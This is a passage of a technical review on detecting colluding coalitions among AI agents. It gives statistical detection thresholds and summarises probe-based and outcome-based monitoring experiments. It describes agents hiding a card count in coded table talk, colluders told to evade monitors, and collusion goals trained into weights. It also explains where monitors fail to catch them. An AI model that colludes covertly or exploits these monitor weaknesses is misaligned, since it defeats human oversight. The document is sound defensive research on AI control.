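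The overseer is in a better position if it knows what suspicious features look like, for instance because it has trained a probe on agents' internal activations. Each agent then gets a noisy label of its own. Mossel and Xu (2015), in *Local Algorithms for Block Models with Side Information*, analyze two equal groups in which each label is wrong with probability e. When agents have many links, the evidence v that an agent receives from its neighbors solves

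v = dλ² · E[tanh(v + √v·Z + U)],

where Z is standard normal and U is ½ ln((1 − e)/e) if the agent's own label is right and minus that if it is wrong. The share of agents placed correctly is the average of Φ((v + U)/√v).

If 60% of the labels are right, this formula gives an accuracy of about 61% at dλ² = 0.5 and 67% at dλ² = 0.9. The links improve on the labels at both values, even though links alone would do no better than guessing. Mossel and Xu prove that no method is more accurate than this when dλ² is below 1. With labels, there is therefore no threshold for beating a coin toss, although links far below the old threshold add very little.

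### A few weak suspects among many

When only a few agents collude, a detector can use per-agent scores to test whether the fleet contains more high scores than chance would produce. Suppose honest agents' scores are standard normal and colluders' scores are higher by δ on average. With 100 colluders among 10,000 agents and δ = 2, the sum of all scores rises by only two standard deviations. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on that sum would detect the coalition 64% of the time, and a test on the single highest score would detect it about 55% of the time.

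Counting the agents with moderately high scores works better. On average, about 13.5 honest agents score above 3 by chance, and the colluders add about 16 more. Raising an alarm when 21 or more agents score above 3 detects the coalition about 95% of the time, with false alarms still below 5%.

The best cutoff depends on how many agents collude and how strongly their scores differ, which the overseer does not know. Higher criticism tries all the cutoffs. If F(t) is the share of agents scoring above t and Q(t) is the share expected by chance, the statistic is

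max over t of √n · (F(t) − Q(t)) / √(Q(t)(1 − Q(t))).

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, show that in large populations this test succeeds wherever the likelihood-ratio test does, although the latter requires both unknown quantities. To state the limit, write the number of colluders as n^(1−β) and the shift as √(2r ln n). For β between 1/2 and 1, reliable detection is possible when r exceeds

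- β − 1/2, if β is at most 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is larger.

In the second range (fewer than about ten colluders among 10,000 agents), the highest score alone reaches the same limit. With more than √n colluders (β below 1/2), the sum can detect even shifts that shrink toward zero. Two of the rules Rose and colleagues use to combine activation probes are closely related to this family of tests.

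As with pair scores, the sum is the test most sensitive to a wrong baseline. If the true honest mean is 0.1 higher than the overseer assumes, the sum shifts by ten standard deviations, while the expected number of honest scores above 3 rises from 13.5 to about 18.7.

### Known members

An investigation may establish which group some agents belong to. Knowing this helps even above the threshold, because links can divide a fleet in two without revealing which half is the coalition.

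Below the threshold, the benefit of knowing some agents' groups depends on the share of agents whose group is known. Zhang, Moore and Zdeborová (2014) found in *Phase transitions in semisupervised clustering of sparse networks* that, for two groups, any fixed share removes the sharp transition, so accuracy rises smoothly with the signal. But Kanade, Mossel and Schramm (2014) prove in *Global and Local Information in Clustering Labeled Block Models* that if the share shrinks to zero as the number of agents grows, any advantage over guessing also shrinks to zero below the threshold.

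Cai, Liang and Rakhlin (2016), in *Inference via Message Passing on Partially Labeled Stochastic Block Models*, give a bound between these two results. If a share f of agents is known and (1 − f)dλ² is below 1, methods that use only an agent's surroundings exceed 50% accuracy by at most a constant times

√( f·dλ² / (1 − (1 − f)dλ²) ).

The expression under the root sums λ^(2k) over the known agents at each distance k. The factor 1 − f appears because once an agent's group is known, the agents behind it add no evidence. Bounding the total evidence by this sum gives a constant of 1/2. At dλ² = 0.8, accuracy on the remaining agents is then at most 60% when the groups of 1% of the agents are known, and at most 70% when 5% are known.

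Zhang and colleagues found that, with more than four groups, accuracy can jump at a critical share of known agents. The jump occurs in the range where an accurate solution exists but a search with no known agents cannot find it. For five groups whose members never link to each other, the jump disappears once about 6% of agents are known, and accuracy then changes smoothly.

When there are very many groups, knowing the group of even a tiny share of agents lowers the requirement from dλ² > 1 to about dλ > 1. At λ = 0.2, this means about five links per agent instead of 25. To classify an agent, the method of Kanade and colleagues looks for two known members of the same group on different branches of the network leading out from that agent. With many groups, two unrelated agents rarely share one, so a match is good evidence that the agent belongs to that group too. The number of groups must be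 large relative to the share of agents whose group is known, so the result does not apply to five groups with a handful of known members.

Knowing some of the members can also help a method avoid the wrong division, such as the division by base model in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues tested belief propagation on a network of 1,222 political blogs, where it often separated well-connected blogs from poorly connected ones. Once enough labels were known, it separated liberal blogs from conservative ones instead.

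Sometimes an audit establishes only whether two agents belong together. A certain answer is a comparison with w² = 1, so if each agent takes part in c audited pairs on average, the condition for two groups becomes

dλ² + c > 1.

At dλ² = 0.7, a fleet of 1,000 agents would need about 150 audited pairs. This calculation agrees with *Statistical Mechanics of Semi-Supervised Clustering in Sparse Graphs* (2011), which finds that a few such constraints only shift the threshold, but that the threshold disappears when there are enough constraints to connect a large part of the population.

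Knowing some members of a single small coalition removes the barrier at ρ = 1/e that otherwise stops belief propagation. *The Power of Side-information in Subgraph Detection* (Kadavankandy, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2016) proves this for coalitions that make up a shrinking share of a population with many links per agent. The result also covers tips about membership that are only sometimes right.

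The recursion from the section on small coalitions shows why. If a share f of the k colluders is known, links to them provide evidence of about c = fρ(n − k)/k before any other agent contributes. The update then becomes approximately

m → c + (1 − f)²ρe^m.

Suppose 1% of agents collude and ρ = 0.3. If no colluders are known, m never rises above 0.49. If 5% of them are known, c is about 1.5 and m rises to 1.8, then 3.1, then 7.2, so the coalition soon becomes easy to detect. This heuristic requires agents to have many links to the known colluders, which they may not have in a small fleet.

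### Logs from several days

If group membership stays fixed and the overseer has T independent graphs of the same agents, their signals add, and the condition for two groups is

T·dλ² > 1.

If each agent has three flags per day and 60% of flags fall within groups, then λ = 0.2 and dλ² = 0.12, so nine days of flags are enough. The flags must be independent from day to day, so repeated flags from the same lasting cause add nothing.

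Agents may also depart from their usual group on some days. Gong, Huang and Li (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Community Detection in Contextual Multi-Layer Stochastic Block Models*, prove the exact threshold for this case, with or without agent features, for any fixed number of sparse graphs. Let η be the correlation between an agent's groups on two different days. For T equally informative graphs without features, their condition simplifies to

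dλ² > 1 / (1 + (T − 1)η²).

If each agent is in its usual group 90% of the time, η is 0.64, and the overseer in the example needs 19 days instead of 9. A polynomial-time method reaches the threshold, but its running time grows as a high power of n, and finding a practical version is still an open problem.

Groups can also drift, so that old logs gradually become irrelevant. Ghasemian and colleagues (2015), in *Detectability thresholds and optimal algorithms for community structure in dynamic networks*, derive a precise threshold for this setting and give two algorithms that reach it. The tree argument for a single graph leads to a simple formula for a long series. Suppose that each agent keeps its group from one day to the next with probability η and otherwise draws one of the two groups at random. Evidence about an agent can then arrive along a link on the same day, which preserves a fraction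 λ of the correlation, or from the same agent a day earlier or later, which preserves a fraction η. An agent reached along a link leads on to d further links and two neighboring days. An agent reached from another day leads on to d links and only one further day. The evidence neither grows nor dies out when the matrix

| Reached by | Onward by link | Onward by day |
|---|---|---|
| Link | dλ² | 2η² |
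| Day | dλ² | η² |

has a largest eigenvalue of 1, and solving for dλ² gives the condition

dλ² > (1 − η²) / (1 + η²).

For only two days, the same argument gives 1/(1 + η²), which matches the theorem of Gong and colleagues.

With dλ² = 0.12, the long-series condition requires η to exceed 0.886, so no number of days is enough if more than about 6% of agents switch groups each day. The overseer would then need more or better flags per day, since longer logs would mostly record groups that no longer exist.

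An overseer should keep the date of each flag, because adding up the daily graphs can discard useful evidence. *Random graph models for dynamic networks* (2016) describes a model in which links within groups can appear and disappear at different rates from links between groups. Even when both kinds of link are equally common on any given day, these rates alone reveal the groups if the series is long enough.

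### Choosing which pairs to compare

For two groups and weak scores, the critical number from Saade and Lelarge is about 4/δ² partners per agent when the overseer picks pairs at random. Each comparison involves two agents, so this is about 2/δ² comparisons per agent. An overseer that concentrates its comparisons can beat guessing with fewer of them.

It first picks a core of m agents at random, with m comfortably above 4/δ², and scores every pair in the core. This is enough to recover the core's two groups better than guessing. Next, it compares each remaining agent with j members of the core and adds up the centered scores, with the sign reversed for one of the core's groups. If the core's labels have correlation c with the truth, the total leans toward the correct group by cδj/2 and has a standard deviation of about √j. The accuracy is therefore

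Φ(cδ√j / 2).

The core requires m(m − 1)/2 comparisons regardless of population size, so the average number of comparisons per agent approaches j as n grows. Even j = 1 gives better accuracy than guessing. The table applies these formulas to 10,000 agents with a shift of 0.5 and a core of 64. The overseer recovers the core agents' groups with about 96% accuracy.

| Design | Comparisons | Per agent | Accuracy |
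|---|---|---|---|
| Core, then 1 comparison each | 11,952 | 1.2 | 59% |
| Core, then 4 comparisons each | 41,760 | 4.2 | 68% |
| Core, then 8 comparisons each | 81,504 | 8.2 | 74% |
| Random pairs, at the threshold | 85,000 | 8.5 | 50% |

This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only random pairs. When almost every other agent takes part in four comparisons, each core agent takes part in about 680. The gain comes from concentrating the comparisons, not from following up on suspicious results, because the overseer can fix the whole plan in advance.

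The advantage is largest when comparisons are few. At about one and a half times the random-pair limit, both designs place roughly 79% of agents correctly. With more comparisons than that, random pairs do better, because each one provides evidence about two agents whose groups are still unknown. The population also has to be large enough to offset the comparisons used to build the core. For a core of 16/δ² agents, as in the table, the population must be well over 64/δ², which is 256 agents at a shift of 0.5 and 1,600 at 0.2.

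Computer scientists have studied a stricter version of this problem, in which the overseer asks whether pairs of items belong together, gets answers that may be wrong, and has to recover the groups completely. *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (Mazumdar and Saha, 2017) proves the first lower bounds on the number of questions, both when they are fixed in advance and when they adapt to earlier answers. *Optimal Clustering with Noisy Queries via Multi-Armed Bandit* (Xia and Huang, 2022) proves that every method needs on the order of n·log n/b² questions for n items when answers are right with probability 1/2 + b/2, and gives a fast method that nearly matches this bound when there are few groups.

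The core scheme is consistent with these bounds. It gets below the random-pair limit only because it is held to a much lower standard, beating a coin toss. To misplace fewer than one of the 10,000 agents on average, it would need about 220 comparisons per agent, even if the core's groups were already known, and this number grows with log n. *Towards a Query-Optimal and Time-Efficient Algorithm for Clustering with a Faulty Oracle* (2021) gives an earlier method that needs a number of comparisons of the same form. For two groups, one part is proportional to n·log n/b² and the other to log² n/b⁴. The second part hardly depends on the number of agents, much like the number of comparisons needed to score a core.

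Small coalitions are harder to find this way because a random core may miss them. If 100 of 10,000 agents collude, a core of 64 contains fewer than one colluder on average. *Recovering Unbalanced Communities in the Stochastic Block Model* (2022) gives a fast method for groups of unequal size, but its guarantee covers only groups larger than about √n·log² n/b. The number of questions also rises as the groups shrink.

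An overseer who already knows some colluders can use them as the core. Suppose it knows ten of the 100 colluders and compares each of the other 9,990 agents with all ten, at a shift of 1 per comparison. This uses 99,900 of the roughly 50 million possible pairs. Dividing each agent's total by √10 gives a per-agent score with a shift of 3.2. A cutoff of 3 would flag about 51 of the 90 remaining colluders, along with about 13 honest agents.

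## Signals measured in experiments with AI agents

To apply the threshold formulas, an overseer must know how far pair scores shift inside a coalition, how noisy those scores are, how many comparisons each agent takes part in, and how large the population and the coalition are. Researchers have begun to measure signs of coordination among AI agents, mostly in the models' internal activations, though some of their scores describe single agents rather than pairs. The completed experiments involve at most a dozen agents at a time, so we can infer little from them about where detection would begin to fail in a larger population.

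### A map of shared information

Berg and colleagues scored every pair of agents by the mutual information between their hidden states, which measures how much knowing one agent's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. They used the Fiedler vector of the matrix of scores to split the agents into two groups. This vector is unreliable when agents have few links, but here every pair had a score.

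In the first experiment, the agents were 12 small neural networks in three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. In every episode, each agent received one target that it shared with its group and another that it shared only with its partner, and then chose one of four actions. It earned a reward for agreeing with its group and a bonus for agreeing with its partner. After 20,000 training episodes, Berg and colleagues estimated the mutual information from 150 further episodes.

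A single cut can at best separate one of the three groups from the other two. It did so in four of five training runs and misplaced one agent in the fifth. Only three of the 2,047 ways to divide 12 agents in two separate a whole group from the others, so the result is unlikely to be luck. Further cuts kept all six pairs together in every run. In a variant, two agents swapped groups partway through training. Rewards dipped briefly and recovered, and the later cuts matched the new groups in all five runs.

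The second experiment used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, instead of interacting agents. The model read short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and its hidden states at the four names stood in for agents. Each run used 200 texts.

| What the texts described | Mutual information within teams relative to across | Runs in which the cut matched the two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Two named teams of two | 1.086 | 5 of 5 |
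| One named team of four | 1.004 | 1 of 5 |
| Two teams, implied by who works with whom | 1.075 | 5 of 5 |
| Four people who all work together, no team names | 1.009 | 0 of 5 |

In the second and fourth rows there were no two teams to find, so the cut should not match any split consistently.

When the team names contradicted the described interactions, the cut matched the names in all five runs. It matched the interactions only when the texts omitted the names. An overseer who applied this method to agents with official team assignments might therefore recover those teams and miss a coalition whose members came from different teams.

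### Shared inputs produce the same map

Berg and colleagues also tested agents that behaved alike without interacting. They trained 12 networks separately, each to imitate its group's fixed rule. Given the same input, members of a group chose the same action 98.4% of the time. Two standard clustering methods, applied to the agents' actions, found the three groups perfectly. The cut based on mutual information did not isolate any of the groups, and the ratio of mutual information within its two parts to that across them was only 1.01. Berg and colleagues conclude that a behavioral monitor would have raised a false alarm where theirs did not.

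However, they measured the mutual information while giving each agent its own random inputs. These networks exchange no messages and keep no memory, so their hidden states depend only on their inputs, and independent inputs guarantee independent hidden states whatever the agents have learned. The coordinated agents of the first experiment would therefore have produced the same empty map. The control shows that the method reports no groups when the hidden states are unrelated, but it does not show that the method can distinguish coordination from a common cause.

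The first experiment has the opposite problem, because members of a group received the same target in each episode, which alone would make their hidden states depend on one another, even before training. When Berg and colleagues gave all the agents in the control the same inputs, the three groups appeared in that map too. They acknowledge that mutual information cannot separate direct interaction from common input, and they recommend using the method for screening, followed by causal or behavioral checks.

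### What a ratio of 1.086 means

The ratios for the language model are close to 1 partly because of the estimator. It sorts each activation into eight bins and compares two activations in a table of 64 cells. With 200 samples, each cell holds about three, and their random unevenness looks like a weak relationship even if none exists. By a standard approximation, B bins and N samples inflate the estimate by about

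(B − 1)² / (2N)

nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The inflation is 0.12 nats with 200 samples. With the 150 samples of the first experiment it is up to 0.16, or less if some bins stay empty.

The six pairs of names had a total mutual information of 2.58 when the texts described two teams and 1.13 when they described one. If these figures are in nats, the bias contributes about 0.74 to each, which is 28% of the first total and 65% of the second. It adds the same amount to every pair, so it pulls the ratio toward 1 without changing the differences between pairs. Subtracting it raises the two-team ratio from 1.086 to only about 1.12. (The paper also gives a ratio of 1.16 for this condition, which would become 1.23.)

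Most of the smallness is therefore real. After the correction, two teammates share about 0.33 nats of information, and two members of different teams share about 0.30. These amounts correspond to correlations of 0.70 and 0.67 between normal variables. Nearly all of the dependence is common to all four names, perhaps because their hidden states come from the same text.

A small ratio can still be a strong signal, because the shift δ depends on the difference between the two averages relative to the noise in a single pair score. Berg and colleagues do not report that noise, but their successes set a rough lower limit on δ. Four names can be split into two teams of two in three ways. If the noise is normal and independent, and the method picks the split with the highest total score within teams, the chance of five correct answers in five runs is less than 5% when δ is below about 0.5.

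Neither experiment varied the noise or the number of agents, so neither measured a detection limit. For three equal groups among 12 agents, the large-population formula would put the limit at a shift of about 0.87, but nobody knows how well the formula describes a population that small. Finding out would require adding noise until the cut failed and then repeating the procedure with more agents.

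### Committees with two colluders

Most other experiments score the agents one at a time. In Rose and colleagues' benchmark, NARCBench, committees of four language-model agents chose between two options. In half of the runs, two members first agreed in a private channel to steer the vote. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, then gave each agent a suspicion score. Rose and colleagues combined the four scores in several ways, such as taking the highest or subtracting the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest.

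Probes trained on these committees were then applied, without retraining, to a blackjack game in which two of the four players invented a code. One player used the code to hide the running card count in table talk so that its partner could adjust its bets. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples. With the best way of combining activations, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of the four models tested.

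However, the test included only 20 honest runs, too few to estimate rare false alarms well. A detector with no false alarms in 20 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%. On a third set of tasks, which included sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, the best method caught 38% of one model's colluding runs when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms.

One of the methods averages the similarity of activations over all six pairs of agents in the committee. On one model, it separated the blackjack runs perfectly. However, the average cannot identify the colluders, and it would become much less sensitive in a large fleet, where colluding pairs are a far smaller share than the one in six here.

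*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) tests a pair score on the same benchmark. Its method, J-PACT, measures what two agents share and needs no labeled examples of collusion. It reaches an AUROC of 0.921 on the committees, averaged over four models, and 0.991 on blackjack, where the supervised probe reaches 0.999. It improves with more rounds, which is consistent with the theory of repeated observations of the same pair. On the third set of tasks, it flags too few colluding runs to test whether it can identify the colluders.

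These AUROC values describe whole runs, but the threshold formulas use the shift of a single pair. Suppose a monitor scores each run by the highest of its six pair scores, and the scores are independent and normal. A run-level AUROC of 0.921 would then require a shift of about 2.8 for the colluding pair, whereas the usual conversion from AUROC to shift would give only 2.0.

The difference matters because a run-level AUROC depends on the number of agents. In a fleet of 100 agents with one colluding pair, an honest pair would usually have the highest of the 4,950 pair scores, and the same shift of 2.8 would give a run-level AUROC of about 0.58.

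### Why the best rule changes from task to task

Rose and colleagues doubt that any single test is best against every coalition, and in their experiments the best rule for combining scores varied between models and tasks. Their example is colluders whose scores rise in only some rounds. The overseer should look at each agent's highest score if the rises are rare but very large, and add up the scores if the rises are small but occur in almost every round.

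The methods also performed differently when nobody had told the agents to collude. In a task used by Rose and colleagues, two agents approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault prevents them from sending enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent was judged to have colluded, for example by approving work it could not verify. Three of the five methods were no better than chance at identifying these rounds. The average pair similarity reached an AUROC of 0.64, and a classifier that used the agents' full activations reached 0.73.

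The agents mentioned their coordination in only two of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues say they do not know whether the other 227 involved deliberate collusion or poor judgment. If many involved no collusion, the low AUROC values may partly reflect faulty labels.

### Instructions and decisions

In the benchmark's committees, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman tested whether probes detect the decision to collude or only the presence of this instruction. They simulated 2,500 discussions in committees of three to eight agents. Some agents received the instruction with a note saying they had decided not to follow it, and these agents refused in the private channel.

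A probe trained in the same way as those of Rose and colleagues did not separate the colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among the honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. In a second task and on two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

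They trained another probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and were free to choose whether to join, so the probe had to learn something about the decision itself. The table shows how well the two probes distinguished colluders from refusers. The last column converts each AUROC into a shift, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

| Probe | Instruction in context | AUROC | Equivalent shift |
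|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with refusers as honest examples | Yes | 1.00 | Too large to estimate |
| Trained with refusers as honest examples | No | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Trained on free choices | Yes | 0.93 | 2.1 |
| Trained on free choices | No | 0.73 | 0.87 |

These shifts apply to single agents, so they cannot replace δ in the formulas for pairs. An overseer could multiply two agents' scores to get a score for the pair, but this would add no evidence.

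The free-choice probe is not yet a practical alarm. With the instruction still in context and honest coordinators added to its training data, it caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 24% at a rate of 0.1%. If one committee in 1,000 colluded, the 1% rate would produce about 22 false alarms for every real one. In variants trained without those coordinators, adding more examples of agents who joined did not clearly help, so Mohsin and Rahman suspect that the signal itself limits detection, at least for models of this size.

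Other scoring choices can make detectors look better than they are. A rule that looks for votes for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 if the monitor scores a committee after the vote, but detects nothing before it. The transcript may contain little evidence before the vote, since in 57% of attempts no colluder had argued publicly for that option. A monitor that reads only text can hardly detect these attempts, however capable it is.

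Mohsin and Rahman also trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The probe trained with refusers still distinguished these agents from honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its old alarm threshold it raised an alarm in 21% to 28% of honest groups. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. An overseer who moves a detector to a new setting would therefore have to recalibrate it on honest agents from that setting.

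This was the only completed experiment that varied both the number of agents and the size of the coalition. At a 1% false-alarm rate, two of the rules for combining scores caught between 82% and 95% of attempts by coalitions of two to seven members. These figures come from the probe that mostly detects the instruction, so they provide little information about how the evidence of a decision changes with coalition size. The probe's detection rate fell from 87% to 71% when all agents were warned about the monitor, and to 55% when the colluders were also told to evade it.

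### Collusion that shows in results

An overseer without access to activations can look at who benefits from the agents' choices. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents allocate, for example, software tasks and hospital resources. They measured each agent's regret, the extra reward it could have gained by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. A coalition's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus its members' average regret.

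This measure applies to a whole coalition, and the auditor has to know its members. In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. They compared 19 models with and without the channel, using ten random starting conditions for each.

The channel had a clearer effect on what the agents wrote than on what they achieved. A language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and its scores were 0.51 higher on average with the channel (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval from −0.52 to 1.19 includes zero. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, hardly more than the nine or ten expected by chance.

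The researchers then ran GPT-4.1-mini, which had shown a large effect, with 50 starting conditions. Its advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They call this result exploratory because they chose the model after seeing the first results. The average change was 0.29 times the standard deviation between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size at a 5% false-alarm rate, an overseer would need about 74 pairs of runs, with one run in each pair using the channel and the other not. If the coalition could be any of the 15 pairs among six agents, a simple correction for testing all 15 would roughly double the number of paired runs needed. In a real deployment, the overseer might have no comparable runs without the channel.

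### Traces of tool use

Agents in a shared market or review system may belong to several companies, so no overseer can inspect all their activations. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this setting that would combine the wording and timing of messages, patterns of tool calls, and the statistical dependence between agents' outputs and outcomes such as who wins an auction. These features mostly describe individual agents or the whole group, not pairs.

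The August 2026 version of the paper contains no measured detection rates. It labels every number in its result tables as an illustrative placeholder. The planned experiments would vary the number of agents from 4 to 16, the share of colluders, and the fraction of messages the monitor can see, so they could supply some of the inputs to the threshold formulas.

The paper does derive a limit that holds for any detector. Let ε be the relative entropy between honest and collusive traces, a measure of how much their distributions differ. A test with false-alarm rate α then detects collusion with probability at most

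α + √(ε/2).

For a normal score with shift δ, ε equals δ²/2, so the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most δ/2. For a single score with a shift of 0.1, this limit is five percentage points.

The limit loosens as evidence accumulates, because the relative entropies of independent observations add. With 100 independent scores, each with a shift of 0.1, the bound allows a gain of 50 percentage points. The best test with 5% false alarms would detect collusion 26% of the time, a gain of 21 points. A covert channel that is almost undetectable in one exchange can thus become detectable in a long log, unless the agents use it too rarely for the evidence to build up.

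### What the formulas still lack

The table shows what each score describes and what would still be necessary to compare the results with a detection threshold.

| Study | What the score describes | Agents in a group | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | Pairs | 12 networks, or 4 names in a text | Noise in the pair scores, results for other group sizes |
| *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* | Pairs | 4 | A shift for single pairs, since the AUROC values describe runs |
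| Rose and colleagues | Single agents, plus one average over all pairs | 4, or 2 without instructions to collude | Shifts for single pairs, results for larger groups |
| *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* | Single agents | 3 to 8 | Pair scores, dependence between agents' scores |
| Nakamura and colleagues | A known coalition | 6 in one experiment | Scores that do not require knowing the members |
| Ghanem | Single agents and the whole group | 4 to 16 planned | All measurements |

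Publishing the full matrix of scores from every run, along with the true coalitions, would fill most of these gaps in the studies of pairs. Anyone could then calculate the shift and the noise, and check whether scores that involve the same agent vary together. Matrices from runs without collusion would be just as useful, because they would show how much structure shared prompts and base models create.

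## The signal strength an overseer needs in populations of realistic size

The thresholds in the earlier sections apply to populations that grow without bound. An overseer with 20 or 200 agents also needs to know how far above the threshold the signal must be for reliable detection, and how often the monitor will accuse honest agents. The requirements below for AI agents are calculated from the published formulas and do not appear in the papers.

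### How the sharp threshold blurs

In a small fleet, chance can hide a coalition or make it stand out. *Finite-size analysis of the detectability limit of the stochastic block model* (Young, Desrosiers and colleagues, 2017) measures this by comparing how well the true groups explain each simulated network with how well "no groups" does. If "no groups" fits better, even someone who knew the true groups would find no evidence for them in that network. Applied to normally distributed pair scores from two equal groups exactly at the threshold, the paper's formula gives a 6% chance that "no groups" fits better with 20 agents, and about 0.02% with 100. The remaining fleets contain some evidence for the true groups, but an overseer who does not know the groups may still fail to find them.

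Young and colleagues also ran a search on 10,000 simulated networks per setting. Each network had 100 or 500 members in two equal groups, with links between a quarter of all pairs. The share of networks in which the search found a division resembling the true one rose smoothly as the signal grew stronger. It never fell to zero, because even an arbitrary division sometimes resembles the true one.

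The infinite-population threshold still predicted the location of this transition well. Young and colleagues adjust it for dense networks, where it becomes a difference in link probability of

2√(ρ(1 − ρ)/n),

with ρ the share of pairs that have a link. Since √(ρ(1 − ρ)) is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no link, this is a shift of 2/√n, the same as for normal scores. For 100 agents and ρ = 0.25, it corresponds to links between 29.3% of pairs within groups and 20.7% of pairs across them.

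*Universal Phase Transition in Community Detectability under a Stochastic Block Model* (2014) reports a similar pattern for a spectral method. With 100 agents in each of two groups, the method recovered the groups only partly over a range of signal strengths, and this range vanished as the groups grew.

Results also vary more among small networks than among large ones. In Ghandali's simulations, a spectral method's accuracy differed by up to nine percentage points between networks of 12,500 agents with identical parameters. Among networks of 200,000 agents, the range was below 1.5 points except near the threshold.

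A small population can also help the overseer. Exact recovery is impossible in a large sparse network, but in Ghandali's networks of 12 agents in three groups, with four links per agent and dλ² = 1.44, the most likely grouping was entirely correct 72% of the time.

For two colluders among 20 agents, we can calculate detection rates directly. The highest of the 190 pair scores exceeds 3.46 in 5% of honest fleets, so setting the alarm there gives a 5% false alarm rate. The formula for large populations puts the detection threshold at a shift of 2.24, but at that shift the alarm sounds in only 16% of fleets with a colluding pair. It sounds in just over half of those fleets at a shift of 3.5, and in 95% at 5.1.

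### The required shift and AUROC

A look is one score for every pair of agents, with fresh noise each time. The table gives the shift that a single look must have for each fleet, with the corresponding AUROC in parentheses.

The two threshold columns use the condition for the leading eigenvector, with k colluders and T looks:

δ = √n / (k√T).

The required signal strength is 2/√(nT) when half the agents collude and 10/√(nT) when a tenth do. When √n agents collude, it is 1/√T regardless of the total number of agents. The AUROC is Φ(δ/√2) in every column.

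The last two columns give the shift at which the overseer misses 5% of coalitions while raising false alarms in 5% of honest fleets. For 100 or more agents, they use the known distribution of the largest eigenvalue of random noise (the Tracy–Widom law). That eigenvalue exceeds

2√n + 0.98·n^(−1/6)

in about 5% of honest fleets. A coalition adds an eigenvalue that averages θ + n/θ, with a standard deviation of about √(2(1 − n/θ²)). Here θ is (k − 1)δ√T for a single coalition and (n − 1)δ√T/2 for two equal groups. The required shift puts this average 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level. The entries for 20 agents come from direct calculations.

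| Agents | Colluders | Threshold, 1 look | Threshold, 100 looks | 5% errors, 1 look | 5% errors, 100 looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Two groups of 10 | 0.45 (0.624)* | 0.045 (0.513)* | 0.95 (0.749) | 0.095 (0.527) |
| 20 | 2 (a tenth) | 2.24 (0.943)* | 0.22 (0.563)* | 5.1 (0.9998) | 0.51 (0.641) |
| 20 | 4 (about √n) | 1.12 (0.785)* | 0.11 (0.532)* | 2.4 (0.956) | 0.24 (0.568) |
| 100 | Two groups of 50 | 0.20 (0.556)* | 0.020 (0.506)* | 0.32 (0.591) | 0.032 (0.509) |
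| 100 | 10 (a tenth and √n) | 1.00 (0.760)* | 0.10 (0.528)* | 1.76 (0.893) | 0.18 (0.550) |
| 1,000 | Two groups of 500 | 0.063 (0.518) | 0.0063 (0.502)† | 0.080 (0.523) | 0.0080 (0.502)† |
| 1,000 | 100 (a tenth) | 0.32 (0.589) | 0.032 (0.509) | 0.40 (0.612) | 0.040 (0.511) |
| 1,000 | 32 (about √n) | 0.99 (0.758) | 0.099 (0.528) | 1.29 (0.819) | 0.13 (0.536) |
| 10,000 | Two groups of 5,000 | 0.020 (0.506) | 0.0020 (0.501)† | 0.022 (0.506) | 0.0022 (0.501)† |
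| 10,000 | 1,000 (a tenth) | 0.10 (0.528) | 0.010 (0.503)† | 0.11 (0.532) | 0.011 (0.503)† |
| 10,000 | 100 (√n) | 1.00 (0.760) | 0.10 (0.528) | 1.13 (0.788) | 0.11 (0.532) |

An asterisk marks thresholds that are too low to use for planning, because reliable detection takes a shift more than 50% larger. The gap depends almost entirely on the size of the fleet. The required shift is about 12% above the threshold with 10,000 agents and 30% above it with 1,000, but more than double the threshold with 20. Since the number of looks grows with the square of the shift, an overseer of 20 agents needs four to five times as many looks as the threshold formula gives.

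Entries marked with a dagger are unreliable for a different reason. They rely on differences of about a hundredth of a standard deviation or less, and a shared prompt or base model could easily cause a larger difference.

We can check the entry for two groups of ten directly by testing all 92,378 equal divisions. For each one, the overseer subtracts the mean score of pairs across the groups from the mean score of pairs within them. In honest fleets, the chance that this difference exceeds 4.88 standard deviations for any division is at most 5%. For the true division, the difference averages 6.88δ standard deviations, so a shift of δ = 0.95 is enough to detect it 95% of the time. The eigenvalue formula gives 0.99, which is surprisingly close for such a small fleet.

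To detect four colluders among 20 agents, scanning all 4,845 sets of four requires a shift of 2.4, compared with 3.0 under the eigenvalue formula. Exhaustive search therefore has a modest advantage here and is easy to run. With 100 colluders among 10,000 agents, it would need a shift of only about 0.5, but there are far too many sets to check.

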